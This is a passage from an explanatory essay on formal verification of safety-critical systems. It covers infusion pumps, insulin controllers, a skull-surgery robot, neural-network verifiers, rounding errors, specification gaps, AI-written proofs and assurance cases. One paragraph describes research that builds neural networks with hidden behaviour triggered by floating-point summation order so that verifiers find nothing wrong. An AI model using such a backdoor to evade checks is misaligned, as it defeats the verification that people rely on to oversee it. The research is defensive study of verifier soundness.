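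Commercial software is more complex. Jiang and colleagues describe an earlier attempt by J. E. Wiggelinkhuizen to verify the firmware design of a Vitatron pacemaker together with models of the heart and the hardware. The check failed at high heart rates because of state explosion. Checking only part of the design was feasible and soon found a deadlock that was already known.

### Infusion pumps

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) helped develop public reference models of infusion pumps after reports of injuries and deaths, many of them involving software defects. One model describes a pain-relief pump that delivers a drug at a set rate and lets the patient press a button for an extra dose, called a bolus.

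In *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011) translated this model into UPPAAL by hand. It had more than 50 states and 100 transitions. Some of the researchers worked at the FDA, which had also published 97 safety requirements for such pumps. The team could verify only 20 of them.

| What the team could do | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
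| Formalise and verify | 20 | No bolus during the pump's self-test |
| Formalise, but not verify without a more detailed model | 23 | Recalculate the remaining drug at the start of every bolus |
| Check only on the finished pump | 31 | Put the date and time on every log entry |
| Not formalise, because the wording was vague or concerned the pump's surroundings | 23 | Keep interruptions in flow "minimal" at low rates |

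All 20 requirements held, but some proofs established less than the English wording suggests. One requirement set a time limit for the self-test. The model did not include the operations in the test, so the team instead proved that the pump raises an alarm if the test takes too long. The FDA's model also lacked time limits for several alarms, so the team took them from the requirements it was about to check. This was a sensible way to complete the design, but it made those proofs less independent.

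The team then used a tool to generate C code from the verified model and ran the code on the hardware of a used pump. The generated code needed hand-written code to communicate with the buttons, sensors and motor. The team tested the combined program but did not prove it correct. In one test, the pump sounded an alarm after it had stayed paused for too long, as the model required.

Manufacturers can adapt the reference models but cannot treat them as approved designs. The University of Pennsylvania does not claim that the information on its project page, *The Generic Infusion Pump (GIP)*, is complete or correct, and it leaves manufacturers responsible for verifying and validating their own pumps.

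### Insulin delivery

An automated insulin system measures glucose under the skin and adjusts a pump. Glucose below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl) can lead to seizures or coma, while levels that stay above 300 mg/dl can cause a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

Chen and colleagues studied a simple controller that chooses one of five insulin rates according to the sensor reading. Their patient model had ten variables, which they reduced to nine or fewer, and they simplified its description of how the body absorbs a meal. They used reachability analysis to calculate every glucose level the model could reach overnight under these conditions:

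| Condition | Range |
|---|---|
| Meal at the start | 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate |
| Glucose at the start | 120 to 160 mg/dl |
| Sensor error | Up to 10 mg/dl in either direction |
| Duration | 12 hours, with a decision every five minutes |

Researchers checked that glucose never falls below 70 or rises above 300, and that it stays between 70 and 180 during the last two hours.

The sensor error makes this calculation difficult. If the true level is 115, the reading may be from 105 to 125. The controller can switch to a higher rate at 120, so the tool has to follow both possibilities. Two possibilities at each of the 144 decisions would give about 2 × 10⁴³ sequences. The researchers therefore merged sets of states that covered the same period. Merging makes the result less precise but does not cause the tool to miss a danger. Each run then took less than half an hour.

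The analysis covered many meals and sensor errors, but only one patient's parameters. It also left out exercise and extra doses that the patient requests. Chen and colleagues intended the controller as a test problem for verification tools, not as a design for clinical use. They also describe a study of glucose control during surgery that proved safety over ranges of patient parameters but left out meals and sensor errors.

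Researchers can also search for failures without trying to prove safety. Chen and colleagues describe one such search, which showed that a published controller violated three of the six properties tested. Another search used the complete software of a controller that had already been through outpatient trials. It found patterns of sensor error that made the software's glucose forecast wrong and prevented the software from stopping or restarting the pump correctly. The researchers wanted to repeat the search with more realistic errors before deciding how serious these failures were.

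### One proof for many patients

In *Glycemic Safety Tube*, Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026) prove that their controller keeps a patient's glucose within a chosen range if the meals, the estimation errors and the controller's settings satisfy six conditions. The proof covers every patient whose parameters lie within stated limits. The controller needs only the patient's usual glucose level.

One condition requires the body to be able to raise glucose again after the pump has stopped. Suppose a patient's usual level is 110 mg/dl and the lower limit is 70. At 70, with the average value for this type of patient model, the body's own regulation raises glucose by 0.028 × 40, or 1.12 mg/dl per minute. The insulin still acting must lower glucose more slowly than that, so the controller has to stop the pump early enough.

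The patient model has only three variables: glucose, insulin in the blood, and the delayed effect of insulin on glucose. A sensor measures only glucose, so software must estimate the other two. Singh and colleagues set the limits on its errors at three standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed, about one estimate in 370 will be outside its limit. With an estimate every five minutes, this would happen nearly once a day for each variable. The theorem would not cover these errors, although a brief excess might do no harm.

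The researchers tested the controller on this model and a more detailed 13-variable simulator, but not on patients. Clinical trials show how hard the goal is to meet. In a six-month trial of 168 people with type 1 diabetes, published in 2019, those using an automated system called Control-IQ kept their glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dl for 71% of the time, compared with 59% in the control group. Even with the system, glucose was outside that range for about seven hours a day.

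Researchers can personalize a model by fitting it to the patient's own records. Kushner, Bortz and colleagues (2018), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Artificial Pancreas Verification and Synthesis*, used such models to verify and tune insulin controllers. The models predict a range of glucose levels instead of a single value, which allows for some variation in how the patient responds. But records from ordinary weeks may contain little information about how the patient responds during an infection or after unusually hard exercise.

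### A pump and a monitor on one patient

Pain-relief pumps often deliver opioids, which can slow a patient's breathing dangerously. David Arney, Miroslav Pajic and colleagues studied a system that connects such a pump to a pulse oximeter, a finger clip that measures oxygen in the blood. A supervising program stops the pump if the readings suggest an overdose.

The researchers published this work from 2010 onwards. They used a detailed simulation to study how the drug affects the patient, and UPPAAL to check a simpler timed model of the patient and the devices. The drug already in the body keeps acting after the pump stops, so the system must detect the problem, send the message and stop the pump before the patient has received too much.

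A lost "stop" message would leave the pump running, so the researchers designed the supervisor to let the pump run only for a limited time, chosen so that the patient would stay safe even if no more messages arrived. When that time runs out, the pump stops by itself.

Suppose each permission lasts 30 seconds, the supervisor renews it every 10 seconds, and the network loses one message in a hundred at random. The pump stops unnecessarily only if three renewals in a row are lost, which would happen about once every four months of continuous use. Real networks often lose many messages together, so interruptions would be more common. If the supervisor cannot reach the pump to stop it, the patient can receive the drug for at most 30 more seconds.

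The guarantee also depends on the oximeter. A patient receiving extra oxygen may keep a normal reading for some time after their breathing slows. A proof based on patients breathing ordinary air would not cover this case.

### Keeping a surgical tool inside its boundaries

Surgeons operating at the base of the skull can use a robot that holds the tool with them. Before the operation, the surgeon marks out a safe region with flat virtual boundaries. The robot lets the tool move freely in the middle of the region, slows it near a boundary and should stop it from crossing.

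*Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues, 2013) proved that one version of the control algorithm was unsafe. That version reduced only the part of the tool's motion directed towards a boundary, and handled the boundaries one after another. Where two boundaries met at an acute angle, correcting the motion for one could push the tool through the other.

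Suppose the tool is in the corner between a horizontal floor and a sloping ceiling that meet at 45 degrees. The surgeon pushes the tool diagonally downwards, parallel to the ceiling.

| Stage | Speed towards the corner | Speed downwards | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's push | 10 mm/s | 10 mm/s | Moving through the floor |
| After correction for the floor | 10 mm/s | 0 | Moving through the ceiling |
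| After correction for the ceiling | 5 mm/s | 5 mm/s | Moving through the floor again |

The algorithm's designers had noticed an irregularity at acute angles but were not sure whether it mattered in practice. An earlier version of the system had been tested on a cadaver.

Kouskoulas and colleagues also found that a fast-moving tool might cross the whole slow zone before the robot reacted, which could take up to 18.2 milliseconds. Their new algorithm predicts the tool's path until the robot can next react. If the path would cross a boundary, the algorithm slows the entire motion by a common factor instead of changing its direction. Slowing the tool further for another boundary cannot undo the first correction, so the order in which the algorithm handles the boundaries no longer matters.

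The researchers used the theorem prover KeYmaeraD to prove that the new algorithm keeps the tool inside any number of flat boundaries at any angles. The proof had 140 main cases and 156,024 steps, and a laptop took 70 minutes to check it. A person had to write the script that guided the proof.

The proof covers the algorithm but not the program that implements it, and it simplifies how the robot converts the surgeon's force into speed. The boundaries also have to be in the right place. If the robot's map of the skull is off by two millimetres, the tool can stay within every boundary and still cut two millimetres too far.

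### A care robot's rules

Luckcuck and colleagues list a study of Care-O-bot, a robot assistant that researchers tested in an ordinary house. Its behaviour follows rules such as "if the fridge door has been open too long, tell the person". Each rule has a priority, and some behaviours can interrupt others. In 2014 Clare Dixon, Matt Webster and colleagues translated the rules into a model that a model checker could search, and proved several properties of the priorities and interruptions.

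These interactions matter in a home because they can prevent a sensible rule from ever being applied. Suppose a robot has to remind someone to take a medicine, but answering the door has a higher priority. If the doorbell kept ringing, the robot might never give the reminder, much as the delivery drone could wait for ever for clearance. The engineer could raise the reminder's priority and set a deadline. Even then, a proof would cover only the robot's behaviour, and the person might still not hear the reminder or take the medicine.

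### Learned treatment and clinical language models

Verification can reveal when a neural network has learned the wrong relationship from medical records. In 2020 Taisa Kushner, Sriram Sankaranarayanan and Marc Breton studied networks that predict a diabetic patient's glucose. They checked the rule that more insulin, with everything else unchanged, must never raise the prediction. Networks trained in the standard way broke this rule although their predictions were accurate. This is probably because people take insulin when they eat, so in the records a large dose often comes just before a rise in glucose. A controller that relied on such a network might give more insulin to a patient whose glucose was already low. The researchers also found a way to train networks that satisfy the rule with little loss of accuracy.

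For many treatments, no patient model is good enough to support a stronger proof. In 2018 a program called the AI Clinician learned how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the records of intensive-care patients. Its developers evaluated it on other hospital records. A verifier could prove that such a program never recommends more than a set dose, but not that the recommended dose is best for the patient, because the records do not show what would have happened under a different treatment.

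Autonomous surgery also relies on experiments. The Johns Hopkins robot that worked on eight pig gallbladders in 2025 completed its task every time, but eight successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 31%. A proof like the one for the skull-surgery robot could show that such a robot's instruments stay inside a region, but not that the robot has identified the right artery to cut.

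The evidence for clinical language models comes from test questions, simulated cases and studies in clinics. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic company, reported a study of nearly 40,000 patient visits in which a language model checked some clinicians' decisions. Reviewers found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians who used it. The clinicians still made the decisions, so the study cannot show how safe the model would be alone. Infusion pumps already check their settings against a drug library. If a language model proposed prescriptions, a separate program could similarly reject any that exceeded a dose limit, but it would not detect a normal dose of the wrong drug.

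### What regulators ask for

The FDA says it has focused its oversight of infusion pump software on the manufacturer's development process and on tests of the whole system. It acknowledges that a good process is only indirect evidence of good software, and that comprehensive testing is possible only for the simplest systems. It describes model-based proof and static analysis, which examines code without running it, as ways to find errors that other methods miss. Manufacturers can include such results in their evidence, but the FDA does not generally require formal proof. IEC 62304, the main international standard for medical software, does not require it either, and has no supplement like aviation's DO-333 to explain when a proof can replace a test.

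The FDA already accepts patient models for some purposes. It lets developers test insulin controllers on a simulator instead of on animals, and the simulator is based on the type of model that Chen and colleagues used. Its 2023 guidance on devices that automatically adjust treatment to a patient's measurements also discusses computer models as part of the evidence. Developers still generally need clinical evidence before they can sell a new type of automated insulin system.

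In December 2024, the FDA issued final guidance on planned changes to devices that use machine learning. A manufacturer can describe in advance how it will update the software and test each update. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A manufacturer that relied on formal proof would have to plan to verify the software again after each update.

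European law requires manufacturers to develop medical software according to the state of the art, manage its risks, verify and validate it, and provide clinical evidence. For AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment, the EU's AI Act adds duties including human oversight and appropriate accuracy and robustness. If a device keeps learning, its manufacturer must also limit the risk that biased outputs distort what it learns next. The Act originally applied these duties from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028. Neither the medical device rules nor the AI Act requires formal proof, though manufacturers can use it to support their claims.

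Care robots that are not medical devices may come under different rules. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists ISO 13482, a 2014 safety standard for personal care robots, including robots that physically assist people. The paper also notes that most existing standards contain little or nothing about autonomy, and that engineers cannot yet turn them directly into formal specifications for a verification tool.

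## What does a proof leave uncovered?

Every proof about a satellite, a drone or an infusion pump shows that the modelled system meets its specification if certain assumptions hold. Some assumptions concern the surroundings, such as the strongest wind a drone will face. Others concern the sensors, the compiled code or the tools that checked the proof. If an assumption is false, the system may still behave well, but the proof no longer gives any reason to expect it.

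### The chance of a violation

The proof rules out a violation on every flight where all the assumptions hold, so violations can occur only on the remaining flights:

P(violation) = P(an assumption fails) × P(violation, given that an assumption fails) ≤ P(an assumption fails)

If the assumptions fail on one flight in 10,000, even a perfect proof can show only that at most one flight in 10,000 ends in a violation. The true rate may be much lower. If only one in 20 of the flights with a failed assumption ends in a violation, the rate is one in 200,000. But engineers must get the one-in-20 figure from tests or operating records, because the proof does not cover those flights.

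When a proof rests on several assumptions, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failure, even if the failures are related. Suppose a drone's proof assumes that the wind stays below a limit, that the position estimate is accurate to a metre, and that the battery sensor works. If these assumptions fail on one flight in 20,000, one in 25,000 and one in 100,000, the bound is again one in 10,000. A battery sensor ten times as reliable would lower the bound by only 9%.

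Engineers also need evidence for each figure. They need about 30,000 flights without a failure to show that an assumption fails on fewer than one flight in 10,000, according to the formula for failure-free tests. Proof therefore doesn't remove the limits of testing, but it often makes the tests easier. Engineers can test a battery sensor on a bench and use weather records to learn how often the wind exceeds a limit, both without risking a drone.

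This calculation bounds only violations of the specification. If the specification is wrong, a flight can satisfy it and still injure someone.

### Specifications that permit harm

IronFleet is a research system that keeps copies of data on several servers so that the data survive if one fails. Its developers proved that the servers together behave like a single reliable one. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found that the specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so a version that acted twice on a duplicated message would have passed the proof. The same omission in the specification of a drug pump that takes orders over a hospital network could permit a double dose.

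Specifications are rarely complete, as Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* points out. Raft is a method for keeping servers' copies consistent, and its core has a formal specification. Programmers who turn it into working software still have to make decisions that the specification leaves open, and they make mistakes in them. (Antithesis sells software testing.)

No proof can establish that a specification captures what people want, but engineers can look for signs that it doesn't. They can try to prove a consequence the specification should have, such as "the pump never delivers more than the total ordered". The proof would fail if the specification allowed repeated doses. Fonseca and colleagues recommend this check, and they also recommend using the specification to verify a second program that depends on it. Engineers can also plant errors in the system and check that the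 proof fails. In the Rules of the Air study, trying the proof on a drone that ignored its sensor would have exposed the weak formula.

### Surroundings outside the model

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight in June 1996. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the rocket's cost as $370 million. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, whose engineers had reasoned that a number related to horizontal velocity would always fit in the 16 bits reserved for it. That was true of Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster, so the number overflowed and the guidance computer shut down. Nobody had used a theorem prover, but a formal proof that relied on the same assumption would not have held for Ariane 5 either.

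Chapar, one of the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, had a similar flaw. Its algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A single lost message could permanently hide an update from some users, and a duplicate of an old message could overwrite newer data. A verified insulin pump has the same problem when a patient's response to insulin during an infection falls outside the modelled range.

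The best remedy is to state the permitted range and check it during operation, as the cruise-control monitor did with its assumptions about the driver. The system also needs a safe response when a value falls outside that range. Ariane 5's computer detected the overflow, but it was programmed to respond by stopping, and the backup computer had just stopped for the same reason.

### What counts as a pedestrian?

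Engineers often cannot write down the assumption they need about camera images. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a specification should cover the inputs a network will receive in use, but that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of them. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels of brightness. Some of these show a handwritten seven, but there is no known formula for identifying them. "Pedestrian" and "tumour" are even harder to define, and doctors looking at the same scan may disagree about where a tumour ends.

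Robustness proofs cover only small regions around known examples. If each pixel in a 28-by-28-pixel image of the digit seven may change by one brightness level, the region around that image contains about 10³⁷⁴ images. But moving the seven one pixel to the left changes many pixels along its edges by far more than one level, so the proof does not cover the new image. For the same reason, such a proof about a camera image of a pedestrian does not cover the image taken after the pedestrian has moved one step.

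In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Software proved to brake for everything it labels a pedestrian could still have failed this way, because such a proof does not cover whether the labels are correct.

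Designers can avoid part of this problem by making the safety rule independent of the label. The rule "never drive into a solid object" needs only distances, which radar and laser sensors measure with errors that engineers can estimate. A tumour detector has no such alternative, so its developers have to measure how often it is wrong on images from the scanners that hospitals will use. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 6% difference in image recognition accuracy once researchers accounted for camera noise and image processing.

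### When the running code differs from the verified network

Most network verifiers analyse exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the proofs don't cover rounding errors. A standard 32-bit number holds about seven significant decimal digits. In 1991 a rounding error contributed to the deaths of 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Their Patriot air-defence system counted time in tenths of a second, which binary numbers cannot represent exactly. After 100 hours the clock was wrong by about a third of a second, and the system failed to track an incoming missile.

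Manino and colleagues give a small example from neural networks. SoftSign, a function that some networks apply inside each unit, divides x by x + 1 when x is positive. In exact arithmetic, a larger x always gives a larger result.

| x | x + 1, exactly | x + 1, as stored | SoftSign, as stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286 | 16.00000286 | 16.00000381 | 0.93749994 |

Just above 16, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.0000019 apart, so the computer rounds the second sum up. It then divides by a number that is slightly too large, and the result falls when it should rise. A proof that relied on SoftSign never decreasing would not hold for this code.

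The order of operations can also change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Subtracting before adding 1 gives the correct answer, 1. Graphics processors divide long sums among many parallel units, so the order can vary from one run to the next.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this effect to build networks in which a sum like the one above switches hidden behaviour on or off. The sum equals 1 in exact arithmetic, which keeps the behaviour off, so a verifier finds nothing wrong. But it equals 0 on the computer that runs the network, and the behaviour appears. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to such attacks. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the verifier would still be analysing a different calculation from the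 one the computer performs.

A separate question is how much this matters for honestly trained networks. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a verified program that checks whether a permitted change to an image could change the label a network gives it. The program compares the gap between the network's two highest scores with the most that such a change could reduce that gap. If the gap is larger, the label cannot change, at least in exact arithmetic.

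For three normally trained networks, Murray found false guarantees only for changes thousands of times smaller than anyone would normally test. He then altered the networks by adding a huge constant in one layer and cancelling it in the next. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but the large numbers produce large rounding errors. One altered network labelled 98.33% of its test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. Yet across the three altered networks, between 0.25% and 7.9% of the guarantees were false, and the search may have missed others. On this evidence, rounding is a minor risk when a team trains its own network, but a serious one when the network comes from a supplier the team doesn't trust.

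Murray's remedy is to calculate the worst possible rounding error and add it to the largest reduction in the gap that a permitted change could cause. If the gap is 2 and a permitted change could reduce it by 1.5, the guarantee holds with a rounding error of 0.1 but not with one of 0.6. The check still takes milliseconds per image. Another remedy is to run the network on whole numbers, because the order in which they are added doesn't affect the result.

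A more direct approach is to verify the program code, including its rounding, but current tools do this poorly. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 problems about neural network code, with 15 minutes per problem. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% wrongly, and left the rest undecided. The set included 296 problems about networks trained for control tasks such as formation flying and docking, and only one tool solved any of these.

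### Errors in tools and connecting code

Four of the eight tools gave wrong answers. An earlier version of another tool, ESBMC, gave 295 wrong answers on the same problems because its programmers had made a mistake in one of its algorithms. They discovered the mistake only when Manino's team released the first version of its test set.

Fonseca and colleagues looked for errors everywhere in their three verified systems. They found 16.

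| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | No requirement to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make the tool accept an incorrect program |
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed if a request arrived in two pieces |
| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. Mature systems without proofs had many protocol bugs. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the contrast is good evidence that proofs remove the errors they cover.

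The faulty parts typically contained only a few hundred lines of code each, so engineers can test them thoroughly. The testing kit that Fonseca and colleagues built detects 13 of the 16 bugs. An infusion pump's hand-written code for its buttons and motor deserves equally thorough testing, because it also connects a verified program to the rest of the system.

The best protection against mistakes in a verification tool is a proof that a small, separate program can check. A mistake in the tool then does no harm unless the checker also misses it. The neural network verifier Marabou can produce such proofs, though its original checker used rounded arithmetic. Researchers have since written one with exact arithmetic, which is more reliable but slower. Murray's work has a similar weakness, since he proved his theory with the proof checker Rocq but the program that applies it to images is unverified.

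### Can anyone prove something about the physical world?

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that nobody can prove how a running program will behave. In his view, a proof applies to a program as a mathematical object, whereas a running program is a physical process, which people can learn about only by observing it.

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes a similar case with the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of internal bugs. The verification did not cover a short circuit, a defective transistor or the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of Mars mission risk to software, and notes that about half of these missions have failed. On those figures, perfect software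 would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

Dickson was responding partly to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), in which David Dalrymple and colleagues propose proving that an AI system meets a safety specification within a mathematical model of the world. He replies that adequate models do not exist for the most serious dangers. He argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

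A critic of the essay replied that the proposals address narrower questions. Engineers could prove, without a model of the body, that a DNA synthesis machine cannot produce certain known pathogens. Designers of medical devices also prove a narrow property when they show that a surgical tool stays inside a boundary, and they use clinical trials to assess the patient's recovery.

Fetzer and Dickson are right that logic alone cannot connect a model to a machine. The bound on violations depends on how often the assumptions fail, and only observation can establish that rate. But this is no reason to prefer testing to proof, since a test also predicts future behaviour only if future conditions resemble those of the test. Engineers can use both, as bridge builders do when they rely on calculations about idealised steel and also inspect the real steel.

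As defenders of proof point out, stating assumptions makes them easier to examine, and engineers can monitor many of them in service, but not all. For example, a drone can measure the wind, but it can detect that its camera has missed someone only if it has a second sensor that fails for different reasons.

Part of the disagreement is about exaggeration. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but that many papers claim too much for it. "This drone is proved safe" claims too much, but a narrower claim may well be true, such as "This program never commands a landing without a clear reading, provided the processor works as specified."

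### What cheaper proofs change

Proofs about real software used to take a great deal of work. The seL4 kernel, which protected the helicopter in the HACMS trials, has about 8,700 lines of C code, and verifying it took 20 person-years, or roughly 435 lines per person per year.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that the proofs run to a billion lines.

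The libraries already had test programs that feed them random data to find crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 of these programs. The proofs guarantee that each program will exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, on every input below 64 megabytes. They apply to a model of the Linux operating system on a RISC-V processor. They do not establish that the libraries compute the right answers, so a library that reads medical scans could swap left and right without crashing.

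Proofs that take less work to produce can largely close the gap between verified code and running code. Claude's proofs are about the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar proof for a complete program on x86, the type of processor in most desktop computers and servers. Engineers could also verify the connecting code where Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs, and repeat a proof after every update.

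Proving more theorems does not close the gaps in specification, surroundings and perception. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. Their company sells this expertise, but their argument fits what a proof guarantees, which is that a system meets its specification if the model and assumptions hold. For example, a language model cannot find out how often the wind exceeds a drone's limit by proving more theorems.

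Language models can still help people find mistakes in a specification, because trying to write requirements formally often exposes them. Tolmach and Klaus describe an Anthropic engineer who asked a model to formalise some existing software and got 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short instructions. People still have to read the result, because a proof checker can check a billion lines of reasoning but cannot determine whether the theorem is the one they needed. Murray used AI to write his proofs but checked the definitions, the assumptions and the statements of the main theorems himself.

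### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence, such as a proof, a test or operating records. The table gives an example for the delivery drone, with invented figures. The main claim is that a landing rarely injures anyone.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Risk per landing |
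|---|---|---|
| The program never touches down without a "clear" reading | Proof | None, if the assumptions hold |
| Someone is on the site in at most 1 landing in 1,000, and the camera misses at most 1 person in 100 | Operating records, and 300 staged tests without a miss | 1 in 100,000 |
| Someone steps under the drone after the last reading in at most 1 landing in 200,000 | Operating records | 1 in 200,000 |
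| The compiled program behaves like the verified one | Tests on the drone's own computer | No reliable figure |

The known risks add up to about one injury in 67,000 landings. Further proofs about the program's decisions would not reduce that risk. A second sensor that missed one in ten of the people the camera missed would reduce it to about one in 167,000. The last row has no number because researchers have little data on how often verified software differs from its model. Someone therefore has to judge whether the tests are enough.

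An assurance case can become outdated when the software or its surroundings change, and engineers mostly update it by hand. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues propose linking each claim to its evidence so that a computer can do part of this work. Their example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops at a higher one. If a monitor detected that an assumption had failed, the software would mark the affected claim as open again. After an update, it would list which claims still hold, which do not and which are uncertain. So far they have built only the part used during design, which rewrites sections of the argument when the results of probabilistic model checking change.

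An assurance case can also be badly wrong. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the fire, had missed the dangers that destroyed it, largely because the people who prepared the case already assumed that the Nimrod was safe. A safety case therefore needs reviewers who did not write it and whose task is to find reasons its main claim might be false.
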